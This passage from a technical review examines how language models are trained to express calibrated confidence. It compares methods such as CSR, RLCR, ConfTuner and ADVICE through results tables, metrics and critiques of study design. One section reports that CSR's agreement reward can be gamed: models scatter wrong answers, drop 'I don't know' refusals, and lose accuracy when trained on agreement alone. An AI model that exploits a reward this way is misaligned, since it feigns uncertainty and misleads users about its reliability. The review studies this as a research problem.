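| RLCR | Stated number | 0.163, 0.702 | 0.199, 0.703 | 0.184, 0.675 |
| CSR | 16 samples | 0.108, 0.834 | 0.111, 0.868 | 0.130, 0.805 |

CSR has the lowest ECE and highest AUROC for all three models, though its lead over Rewarding Doubt on Mistral is tiny. However, the rows use different measures. For three of the methods, confidence comes from the semantic entropy of 16 samples, and a question counts as correct for AUROC if at least half the samples are right. For RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, confidence is the number the model states with a single answer. The table doesn't include stated confidence from the untrained models, so RLCR's lower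 AUROC doesn't show that training made the ranking worse.

Comparing CSR with the untrained model is fairer, but ECE still depends on how entropy is converted to a percentage. Yu and colleagues use $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is semantic entropy. If three meanings have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives a confidence of 0.45, even though the most common meaning has a share of 0.7. When they trained a classifier to estimate correctness from the samples' word overlap and probabilities, ECE for untrained Llama fell to 0.029, slightly better than CSR's 0.031. Much of Llama's calibration error can therefore be removed without changing the model. CSR still had a higher AUROC with this classifier, 0.792 against 0.750, so its improvement in ranking is more convincing than its improvement in calibration.

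CSR's gain also depends on whether the prompt includes passages. When the Qwen models trained and answered with passages, most of CSR's advantage over the ordinary right-or-wrong reward disappeared. CSR's average AUROC over three datasets was 0.789, against 0.780 for the ordinary reward and 0.710 for RLCR. RLCR still scored lowest with passages, so their absence can't fully explain its low score in the main comparison.

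Yu and colleagues also tested whether grouping answers by meaning matters, by replacing the judge of meaning with a measure of word overlap in both training and evaluation. For Qwen on MS MARCO, where answers are often full sentences, CSR's AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.651. But the untrained model's AUROC also fell, from 0.704 to 0.608, and that drop can only come from the change in evaluation. For Mistral, AUROC similarly fell by 0.131 with CSR and by 0.109 without training. Word overlap is a poor measure of agreement between sentences. But these results give little reason to think that training on meaning taught the models much more than training on word overlap.

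### Whether CSR teaches doubt or scattering

CSR changes the distribution of answers but does not train the model to report that distribution. Yu and colleagues say that they do not claim better stated confidence or spontaneous refusal. Their results therefore can't show that the model can describe its own uncertainty, but they may show whether it has information about when it is likely to be wrong.

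The model writes each answer without seeing the others. To make only its wrong answers disagree, it must spread its probability more widely on the questions it is likely to get wrong. It therefore needs some information about which questions those are, but how difficult a question looks could be enough. A model could learn to vary its guesses when a question contains obscure names and to repeat its best answer otherwise.

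The reward encourages this. On a question the model never answers correctly, only disagreement among its samples earns a reward. Even when the model is sometimes right, a wrong answer can earn more than a right one. A right answer whose share of the distribution is $a$ earns $1 + \lambda a$ on average, while a wrong answer that no other sample repeats earns $\lambda$. By the end of training, when $\lambda$ is 1.2, the wrong answer earns more if $a$ is below one sixth. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA was only 27% after training, so $a$ was probably below one sixth on many questions.

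Yu and colleagues give an example in which Llama was asked who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric. The correct answer is Justice Harlan. Before CSR training, the model answered "George Carlin" in 10 of 16 samples and gave three other names in the rest. After training, it answered "George Carlin" five times and gave ten other wrong answers in the remaining samples, including Lillian Hellman and Aldous Huxley. The derived confidence fell from 0.353 to 0.113. The lower score is a more useful warning of a wrong answer, but eight of the new names had not appeared in the original samples, so the training did more than reveal variation that was already there.

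CSR also discourages refusals, which express doubt more directly. They made up 12.6% of the untrained Llama's HotpotQA samples, but only 0.1% after training. Sixteen replies of "I don't know" would probably form one cluster and count as a confident wrong answer, so varied guesses earn a higher reward than repeated refusals.

Training on the agreement reward alone provides the clearest evidence that a model will exploit it. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples. With the correctness term, accuracy rose to 27%, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone. Even with both terms, accuracy can be sensitive to their weights. On Qwen3-14B, the usual weights lowered accuracy, and Yu and colleagues had to reduce the range of $\lambda$ to 0.5–0.7.

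Results on the three datasets not used in CSR training are evidence against indiscriminate scattering. AUROC was higher than for the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and dataset, while average accuracy across them fell by only a relative 1.1%, so the models must mostly have scattered their answers on questions they would have gotten wrong anyway. CSR also did better with four other ways of estimating confidence from the samples, but this is weak evidence about scattering because scattered answers look uncertain by any measure of agreement.

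The model may still be relying on how hard a question looks, because obscure names suggest difficulty in trivia and web searches too. A better test would use questions on which the model always gave the same answer before CSR training, and match those it got right with equally hard-looking ones it got wrong. If CSR made its answers vary only on the questions it got wrong, the model would have to be using something beyond apparent difficulty and its original spread of answers. Yu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

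## Transfer to new topics, new tasks and other models' answers

A model that has learned only a table of confidence levels by topic, such as 90% for geography and 40% for chemistry, has no entry for law. If a fine-tuned model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones on a new kind of question, it isn't using such a table.

A fine-tuned model whose confidence scores transfer to new topics could still be using cues to difficulty, such as obscure names or long numbers. These cues carry over from one subject to another, and a model can use them without representing what an answer means. CSR's higher AUROC on unfamiliar datasets therefore doesn't establish whether it learned semantic uncertainty.

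Calibration and ranking can also transfer separately. Suppose a model is trained on questions it answers correctly 25% of the time, then tested on questions it answers correctly 65% of the time. If its confidence scores track correctness, they could rank the new answers as well as the old ones but be too low overall, so ECE would rise while AUROC stayed the same. AUROC is therefore a better guide than ECE to whether the signal carried over to a new topic.

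### GPT-3 on unfamiliar arithmetic

Lin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022 on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their CalibratedMath question set contains 21 kinds of arithmetic task, divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. The training questions all involved addition or subtraction. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each sub-task. Each target was a sub-task average, so a lookup table with about 100 entries could hold all the targets.

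They then tested the model on two other sets of questions. Multiply-divide questions have one right answer, while Multi-answer questions have several, as in "Name any prime number below 208". They kept GPT-3's original answers fixed, so only the confidence could change. In the table, squared error is the Brier score, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of equal size. Both are percentages, and lower is better.

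| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, fine-tuned | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Stated word, fine-tuned | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Probability of the answer string, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, fine-tuned | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
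| Regression on simple heuristics | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| One constant for every question | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

The five words were arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", which worked very slightly better than "low" and "high". The labels apparently did not need to already have a meaning related to confidence.

On Multi-answer, the stated number clearly did best. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% there and 21% on the training tasks, so the model had to raise its confidence on an unfamiliar kind of question, and it did, though not by enough. On Multiply-divide, the stated number was no better than the constant, so Lin and colleagues overstate the result when they say it generalizes well to both sets.

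The constant's errors imply that GPT-3's overall accuracy was about 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. Always giving the average accuracy for each set as the confidence would have produced squared errors of 24.4 and 14.6, and the stated number scored close to this on both sets. It must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, because otherwise its calibration error of 16.4 points would have pushed its squared error on Multi-answer to at least 27. But its miscalibration added roughly as much squared error as those distinctions removed.

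When they trained on Multiply-divide instead and tested on Multi-answer, the stated confidence had a calibration error of 40.7 points, compared with 39.5 for a constant confidence. Targets above 50% were rare in training, and GPT-3 seemed to output only numbers it had seen there. That would have limited its stated confidence even if a good internal signal had carried over.

Multi-answer also separates the distribution explanation from the other two. A model asked to name a prime below 208 might spread its probability over many of the 46 correct answers, so its semantic entropy would be high even if every answer it gave was right. If stated confidence followed that spread, it would be low. On these questions, the probability of GPT-3's answer string was far too low, but its stated confidence was closer to the actual accuracy. This suggests that stated confidence did not depend only on how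 the probability was spread. A correctness signal would explain the result, but so would a lookup, because the wording of a question like "Name any number smaller than 100" shows that it is easy.

### Whether GPT-3 already had the uncertainty

Lin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to express uncertainty it already had, which is the readout explanation. They first tried to rule out simple heuristics by training a logistic regression on the number of digits, the operator and the number format. The confidence GPT-3 stated in words beat the regression by 5.0 points of squared error on Multiply-divide but only 0.7 on Multi-answer. The regression's training data contained no multiplication signs, so it could not learn that multiplication is harder than addition, whereas GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic. The comparison therefore rules out a crude lookup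 based on those three features, but not one that also draws on what GPT-3 learned from that text.

They also showed that GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated with 50 examples in its prompt as it was after fine-tuning, although the two tests converted its output to a confidence differently. Fifty examples cover a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so Lin and colleagues doubt that the model could have learned new features from them. That seems right, but the existing features it used may have represented how hard the question was rather than whether its answer was correct.

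The embedding analysis has the same weakness. Lin and colleagues found that a trained two-dimensional projection of embeddings of question-and-answer pairs separated right from wrong answers reasonably well on Multiply-divide. But the embeddings came from another version of GPT-3, fine-tuned to compare the meanings of texts, so they represent the written question and answer, not the state of the model that answered. The linear probe's squared error on Multiply-divide was also 14.0, barely below the 14.6 from always predicting the average. Lin and colleagues rightly call this evidence tentative.

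### A thousand graded answers

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer across a much wider range of questions than arithmetic. The experiments used models that are now old, namely LLaMA-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers gave a model a question and a proposed answer and trained it to predict whether the answer was right. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to "yes", rather than having it write a number.

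The full training set held about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks. Training on 1,000 worked almost as well, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. The main test was MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options.

Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe on the model's frozen last layer with LoRA training, which changes the model's features. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but doing well on open-ended questions required LoRA. A probe trained on multiple choice also transferred poorly to open-ended questions, where the LoRA model trained on multiple choice beat even a probe trained on open-ended questions.

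This makes it less plausible that a finished correctness signal only needs connecting to an output, which is the simplest version of the readout explanation. The signal could still have been present in an earlier layer, because the probe read only the last one. In Cacioli's Gemma model, a probe on a middle layer worked better than one on the last layer. LoRA may have moved an existing signal to where the output could use it, or it may have built a new one from other features.

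The LoRA models also transferred across subjects. They did about as well on social science as on other fields, although the training data contained almost no social science. They also gave lower confidence to questions with no known answer. Both results are evidence against the explanation that the models only memorized a confidence level for each topic. But the second result may not reflect the models' own uncertainty, because a reader with no access to the model could also notice that a question is unanswerable.

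### Swapping the answers and swapping the judge

Kapoor and colleagues tested the lookup explanation more directly by keeping the questions and the right-or-wrong labels but replacing the model's answers with incorrect options. A model trained on this data can learn which questions tend to produce errors, but not how an answer relates to its label. It did about as well as the frozen probe, though much worse than the model trained on the real answers.

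The gap shows that the properly trained model used the answer as well as the question, which agrees with what Hager and colleagues found when they added wrong answers to T5-base's training set. The gap may exaggerate the answer's importance, though, because training on deliberately wrong answers could disturb a model's judgement of ordinary ones. A copy trained on questions alone would have been a cleaner control. The result is more damaging to the probe, because if patterns in the questions alone can match its score, that score is little evidence that the model holds a signal about its own answer.

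Kapoor and colleagues then tested whether models could predict each other's errors. Mistral 7B, trained on LLaMA-2 7B's graded answers, predicted that model's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. Classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings were competitive with the frozen probe, but LoRA training was much better than either. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the learned uncertainty is probably not specific to the model that produced the answer. *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains confidence with a version of the Brier score, similarly reports that its method generalizes to black-box models such as GPT-4o.

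If another model can judge a model's answers as well as the model itself can, accurate confidence doesn't require self-knowledge. The other model might use the apparent difficulty of the question, or it might use information about the subject to detect a wrong answer. A model judging its own answers could do the same, and calling this "knowing what it doesn't know" would be misleading.

But Mistral's win doesn't show that LLaMA lacked self-knowledge, because Mistral may be the better judge of any answer. Suppose its wider knowledge is worth 0.05 of AUROC and judging one's own answers is worth 0.03. Mistral would still beat LLaMA on LLaMA's answers by 0.02. Let $A_{ij}$ be the AUROC of judge $i$ on the answers of model $j$, with $L$ for LLaMA and $M$ for Mistral. The quantity that isolates self-knowledge is

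$$(A_{LL} + A_{MM}) - (A_{LM} + A_{ML})$$

If the effects are additive, differences in the judges' skill and in the difficulty of the two sets of answers cancel, leaving twice the advantage a model has in judging its own answers, or 0.06 in this example. We can't tell from $A_{ML}$ exceeding $A_{LL}$ whether that advantage is zero.

Cross-model success doesn't refute the distribution explanation either. Models trained on similar text may have similar distributions over answers, so Mistral could score LLaMA's answer "Sydney" by the probability Mistral itself assigns to Sydney. This would still use a distribution over meanings, but confidence would depend on the scoring model's information about the world, not on private access to the answering model's state.

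### From trivia and mathematics to medicine and law

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, studied stated confidence in two newer models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. As in uncertainty distillation, they computed each confidence target from agreement among the model's samples and corrected it to match accuracy. They drew ten samples per question, counted equivalent wordings as the same answer only for TriviaQA, and added a little random noise to the corrected number before pairing it with the most common answer.

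The models trained on three datasets together: MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions), GSM8K and TriviaQA. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by an average of 0.17 on new questions from those datasets, and by 0.05 on three benchmarks outside the training data. The table gives the results on those three benchmarks. "Both" refers to models that also trained on comparing pairs of questions.

| Model | Benchmark | AUROC: before, numbers only, both | ECE: before, numbers only, both |
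|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | TruthfulQA | 0.67, 0.73, 0.76 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71, 0.75, 0.79 | 0.23, 0.18, 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | LegalBench (law) | 0.58, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.33, 0.20, 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | TruthfulQA | 0.66, 0.67, 0.63 | 0.08, 0.18, 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.54, 0.71, 0.75 | 0.27, 0.09, 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | LegalBench (law) | 0.60, 0.64, 0.71 | 0.34, 0.08, 0.03 |

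Training on numbers improved ranking in all six cases, although the gain for Llama on TruthfulQA was only 0.01. Calibration got worse on TruthfulQA for both models, probably because Steyvers and colleagues had made the training sets harder by removing many questions on which all ten samples agreed. GPT-4.1-mini answered between 21% and 49% of the matching test questions correctly, but 81% of TruthfulQA. A model trained to report the low confidence that suits harder questions would be underconfident on TruthfulQA even if its ranking improved.

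Medicine and law were also not entirely new subjects, because MMLU-Pro includes questions on health and law. The benchmarks and their formats were new, but a lookup could have had entries for both fields. The results after training on a single dataset fit this concern. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on MMLU-Pro started near chance and reached 0.68 after training on MMLU-Pro, 0.62 after GSM8K and 0.55 after TriviaQA. Training on GSM8K lowered its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.75 to 0.71. Broader training data helped, but it would help whether the model had learned a more general signal or a lookup with more entries.

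As a control, Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw shares without converting them to accuracy. ECE was 0.27 worse, but AUROC hardly changed. In the earlier uncertainty distillation result, Llama-3B's ranking had suffered without the conversion. Since GPT-4.1-mini could print any number to two decimal places, the control supports the view that Llama-3B's ranking suffered because it had only five coarse phrases to choose from.

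More varied confidence values do not by themselves show finer knowledge. With noise in the targets, GPT-4.1-mini printed 81 different values on TriviaQA, compared with 12 without it, but its ranking was no better on average.

### Stating a number and comparing two questions

If a model's confidence comes from one internal signal, training the model to state its confidence as a number might also help it pick which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by training separate copies of a model on the two tasks. In the comparison task, the target was the question on which the model's sampled answers agreed more. The score below is how often the model chose that question.

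| Training of GPT-4.1-mini | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Comparisons only | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Numbers only | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Training on numbers did not improve comparisons, and training on comparisons lowered the AUROC of stated numbers on these benchmarks by an average of 0.02. Training on both helped GPT-4.1-mini with both tasks. For Llama, it improved stated numbers on average but made comparisons worse than training on comparisons alone did, with a combined score of 0.66 against 0.69.

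Steyvers and colleagues infer that the models learned two separate routines rather than two ways of expressing one signal. This is reasonable, but the readout explanation is also possible. Even if both tasks use the same signal, learning to connect it to the characters "80%" need not help the model choose between "Q1" and "Q2".

The tasks also measure confidence at different times. The model states its confidence as a number after it has answered, so that number can depend on the answer as well as the question. When it chooses between two questions, it hasn't answered either and has to predict from the questions alone. A fairer test of whether the tasks share a signal would have the model answer both questions before comparing them.

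Comparison training contained no numbers, but it still improved GPT-4.1-mini's stated numbers on new questions from two of the three training datasets, raising their AUROC from 0.52 to 0.60 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.75 to 0.78 on TriviaQA. Llama's AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.73 to 0.67, so any transfer between the two tasks seems to depend on the model.

Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that the models base their confidence on the variability of their own samples, which would support the distribution explanation. They argue that the models' choices matched agreement among samples better than correctness. Their scores for GPT-4.1-mini don't show this consistently. After comparison training, its choices matched agreement better on TruthfulQA (0.68 against 0.56), but matched correctness better on MetaMedQA (0.80 against 0.75) and LegalBench (0.66 against 0.58). Each score also uses a different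 set of pairs. And because the training targets were based on agreement, a closer match to agreement would show that the model had learned its targets but not how it had learned them.

### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

*Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) finds that confidence training on reasoning tasks carries over to other reasoning tasks, often improving calibration without reducing accuracy. Training on tasks that involve retrieving or copying information also carries over to other tasks of that kind. But training does not transfer between the two families, and training on one lowers both calibration and accuracy on the other.

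The single-dataset results of Steyvers and colleagues look similar, although TriviaQA without its passages tests recall rather than retrieval from a text. After confidence training on TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6%. But one model trained on all three datasets did about as well on each as models trained on that dataset alone. The same network can evidently learn confidence for different kinds of task when it trains on all of them, even though training on one kind doesn't help much with another.

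Confidence training on one reasoning task may carry over to others because the model writes out its work. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) found that, after this training, the model's least confident answers were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's answers and often included explicit checks. The same pattern appeared on reasoning tasks outside the training set. Length and self-correction could signal difficulty in any task with written reasoning, but they would help little when the answer is a phrase copied from a passage.

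A classifier with no access to a model's hidden states can show much the same pattern. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), an external classifier used features of the reasoning that models wrote when judging their confidence. It reached AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68 when trained on one of two mathematics benchmarks and tested on the other, but it was at chance between computation and factual recall. Surface cues can therefore produce some transfer within a family of tasks without producing any outside it. A readout of several task-specific signals would produce the same pattern, so this pattern alone can't show whether a model relies on such signals or on surface cues.

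*Confidence is Not Universal* restores transfer between the families by splitting confidence into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about where the evidence is. Supervised fine-tuning is enough once the labels make this distinction. This counts against a single all-purpose correctness signal, which should have transferred without the split. The result fits a model with at least two signals, each useful for a different kind of error, but it would also fit a lookup for which the set of cues had been specified.

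The distribution explanation can also account for the failure, but only if the spread of answers relates differently to accuracy in the two families. This is plausible because a model that makes slips in long calculations will often reach a different wrong result each time, so its samples disagree. But if a model picks the wrong sentence from a passage, it may copy that sentence in all ten samples, so its answers agree even though they are wrong.

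## Tests with reworded answers and competing answers

Transfer experiments change the question, so a model can do well on them by recognizing signs of difficulty that many subjects share. Other tests keep the question fixed and change only the answer. Confidence that depends on meaning should stay the same when only the answer's wording changes. It should usually change when the meaning does, though not if both answers are equally likely to be right.

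The ten sampled answers about Australia's capital show why both tests matter. The table compares three ways of assigning confidence to each answer: a constant, the share of samples with exactly the same wording, and the share with the same meaning.

| Answer | Constant | Same wording | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| "It's Canberra" | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| "Sydney" | 80% | 20% | 20% |
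| "Melbourne" | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Only the share of answers with the same meaning passes both tests. The constant confidence score passes the test with reworded answers but fails the one with competing answers. The share of answers with identical wording fails both, because it gives the two Canberra answers different confidence and gives "It's Canberra" the same confidence as "Sydney".

### Measuring stability and sensitivity

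Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turn these two demands into scores. They draw ten answers per question at temperature 0.7 and have GPT-4o group them by meaning. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence within the largest cluster, averaged over questions. Sensitivity compares the largest cluster with the smallest:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\Delta_i(\text{largest}, \text{smallest}) - \Delta_i(\text{largest}, \text{largest})\bigr|$$

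Here $\Delta_i$ is the average gap in confidence over all pairs with one answer from each of the two clusters. Neither score requires knowing the correct answer.

In the example, the constant has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. The share of each meaning has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.6, and the share of identical wordings has a stability of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.09. A stability of 0.95 is not impressive, since the share of identical wordings is 1.5 times as high for "Canberra" as for "It's Canberra".

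Xia and colleagues also simulate a confidence score that equals each question's true chance of a right answer, whichever answer the model gave. This is the best possible score based on the question alone. With difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, it has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Like the topic-only model, it does well on both measures, and only its sensitivity of 0 shows that it doesn't depend on the answer.

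They then tested ten real methods on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models of 7 to 123 billion parameters, with 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows averages over the models for seven of the methods on SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about little-known subjects).

| Method | What training fits | SciQ: AUROC, stability, sensitivity | PopQA: AUROC, stability, sensitivity |
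|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Nothing | 0.64, 1.00, 0.03 | 0.66, 0.98, 0.07 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer | Nothing | 0.73, 0.97, 0.18 | 0.80, 0.94, 0.25 |
| Probability of the answer string | Nothing | 0.68, 0.92, 0.17 | 0.84, 0.94, 0.20 |
| The same, after Platt scaling | Two numbers that rescale it | 0.68, 0.98, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.99, 0.04 |
| Calib1 | A separate model that predicts correctness | 0.60, 0.97, 0.07 | 0.78, 0.97, 0.07 |
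| P(IK) | A probe at the end of the question | 0.68, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.82, 1.00, 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | A probe at the end of the answer | 0.75, 0.92, 0.21 | 0.88, 0.95, 0.10 |

Four of the ten methods involve training, and all four are in the table. None fine-tunes the answering model, so these results can't show how confidence training affects a model's stated confidence, but they do show how little the usual scores depend on the answer. P(IK) uses the hidden state from before the model writes anything, so its sensitivity must be zero. Its AUROC on PopQA is still 0.82, and it had the best average rank across the study's six measures. Across methods and models, sensitivity had only a weak rank correlation with AUROC (0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement).

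The sensitivity score also has flaws. Platt scaling leaves the order of the answers unchanged, as the identical AUROCs show, but it lowers sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04 on SciQ. This is because the score measures how far confidence moves, so a method that uses the answer fully but outputs a narrow range of numbers will score badly. The score also ignores direction, so raising confidence for the rarer, less likely answer counts as much as lowering it. In the simulation, a method that assigned 0 or 1 at random according to difficulty reached a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as the probability of "True" on SciQ. The random method's stability was only 0.72, so using both scores is more informative than using either alone.

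### Why stated confidence looks steady

Stated confidence also changes little when the wording of the instructions changes. Xia and colleagues tested ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", on the same question. Their robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across the versions that led to equivalent answers. Prompted stated confidence scored 0.99 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA.

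Much of this steadiness may come from the narrow range of confidence values that models state. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that older models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Values confined to that range can't have a standard deviation above 0.10, so stability and robustness scores would be at least 0.90 however the values were produced. Values drawn at random from the range would score about 0.94.

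Changing who the answer is attributed to has a clearer effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate the same answer, with the same wording, either as their own or as the user's. All of them gave significantly higher confidence to answers presented as their own, and their calibration was worse. This fails the first demand in a way that rewording the instructions would not reveal.

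A model can also give the same high confidence to answers that contradict each other. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that states 90% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the two numbers should add up to no more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess to suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because it appears in the prompt.

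### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, call this problem answer-independence. If a model barely uses its answer when it states its confidence, then its distribution over confidence expressions $C$ will be almost the same for two different answers $a_i$ and $a_j$ to the question $q$:

$$P(C \mid q, a_i) \approx P(C \mid q, a_j)$$

They tested this on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B by placing different answers after the same question. For TriviaQA they used up to 30 answers sampled from the model, and for multiple-choice datasets they used the four options. They compared the resulting confidence distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) for distributions with no overlap. Most pairs had a divergence near zero, but some had a much larger one.

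A small divergence can be correct, because two wrong answers may deserve the same low confidence. With four options, three of the six pairs contain two wrong answers, so a model that gave 91% to the right option and 3% to each of the others would have a divergence of zero on half of the pairs. But these models' stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56 on TriviaQA, MMLU and LogiQA (a set of logic questions).

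*ADVICE* also gives the name of the training method that Seo, Lim and Kim propose as a remedy. They start with 4,000 TriviaQA questions and keep those that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. They pair each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model, which leaves 1,000 to 2,000 questions per model. They then train a LoRA adapter with the ordinary loss on the right answer and three further terms:

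$$L_{\text{JSD}} = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.6 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_r, P_w)\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (\mu_r - \mu_w)\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{sum}} = \bigl|1 - (\mu_r + \mu_w)\bigr|$$

$P_r$ and $P_w$ are the model's distributions over confidence expressions after the right and the wrong answer, and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_w$ are the average confidences under them. The first term pushes the two distributions apart, and the second makes sure the right answer gets the higher confidence. The third makes the two confidences add up to 1, which is correct only if no third answer is possible.

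Looking up confidence from the question alone can't lower the first two terms, because it gives both answers the same confidence. The design therefore challenges the lookup explanation more directly than training on one answer per question does. However, all three terms reach zero only when the model is certain that the right answer is right and the wrong one is wrong. No term rewards the model for assigning 70% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, so the loss does not guarantee calibration.

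### What training on pairs achieves

The training used only TriviaQA. Seo, Lim and Kim compared the result with ConfTuner.

| Model | Training | TriviaQA: ECE, AUROC | MMLU: ECE, AUROC | LogiQA: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.169, 0.562 | 0.269, 0.508 | 0.538, 0.505 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ConfTuner | 0.052, 0.663 | 0.139, 0.582 | 0.286, 0.544 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ADVICE | 0.104, 0.770 | 0.086, 0.692 | 0.230, 0.579 |
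| Mistral-7B | None | 0.328, 0.516 | 0.353, 0.515 | 0.518, 0.521 |
| Mistral-7B | ConfTuner | 0.081, 0.803 | 0.360, 0.708 | 0.248, 0.631 |
| Mistral-7B | ADVICE | 0.145, 0.747 | 0.287, 0.627 | 0.356, 0.593 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 0.219, 0.527 | 0.210, 0.501 | 0.391, 0.509 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ConfTuner | 0.057, 0.827 | 0.110, 0.757 | 0.184, 0.714 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ADVICE | 0.062, 0.774 | 0.056, 0.659 | 0.119, 0.578 |

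ADVICE improved both measures in every case, and accuracy hardly changed. It also worked with confidence formats absent from its training. The models had trained on letters and single digits, but Llama's ECE for percentages on TriviaQA fell from 0.186 to 0.053. This suggests that training changed something the formats share and did more than teach the model which letter to print.

ADVICE compares less favourably with ConfTuner than Seo, Lim and Kim suggest. They report that ADVICE did better in 19 of 24 comparisons on MMLU and LogiQA, but their table shows it ahead in 16. These comparisons also include two other measures of error. For Mistral and Gemma, which they trained with both methods on the same dataset, ConfTuner had the higher AUROC on all three test sets. For Llama, they used ConfTuner's released model, which was trained on different data. Training explicitly on the contrast between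 two answers therefore isn't necessary for good ranking, and it may not be the best way to achieve it.

To check that training had made confidence depend on the answer, Seo, Lim and Kim replaced the answer with padding tokens. The untrained models remained highly confident, while the trained models moved towards low confidence. This shows that the trained models respond to whether an answer is present. But replacing the answer removes both its wording and its meaning, so the test can't show which of them matters.

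This is a real concern because the right answer in each pair is usually the model's first choice, while the wrong answer is a less likely sample. The model could therefore lower its loss by using the probability of the string it has just read. Its confidence would then fall when "Canberra" was changed to "Sydney", but it might also fall when "Canberra" was changed to "It's Canberra". Trained models can have this problem, since RLCR's stated confidence varied widely among equivalent answers. Measuring stability and sensitivity before and after ADVICE training would show whether the model had gained one at the expense of the other.

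*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) starts from nearly the opposite hypothesis, that answering a question distorts the model's estimate of whether it can answer correctly. In its method, the model estimates how many questions in a set it could get right, without answering them. Such an estimate may reduce overconfidence, but like P(IK), it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question.

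### Whether a model can name the competing answers

A model whose confidence passes both tests may still be unable to name the competing answers. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *SelfReflect*, defines an ideal summary of a model's possible answers as one that contains exactly the same information about the model's next answer as a large set of its sampled answers.

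To measure how close a summary comes to this ideal, they draw 50 answers to a question, then draw further answers and hide one word at a time. A judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 samples. The score is the average distance between the two predictions:

$$m = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[W_1\bigl(p_J(b_i \mid q, s, b_{-i}),\; p_J(b_i \mid q, a_{1:50}, b_{-i})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

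Here $s$ is the summary, $a_{1:50}$ are the samples, $b_i$ is the hidden word, $b_{-i}$ is the rest of the new answer, and $p_J$ is the judge's prediction. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability that turns one prediction into the other. Lower scores are better.

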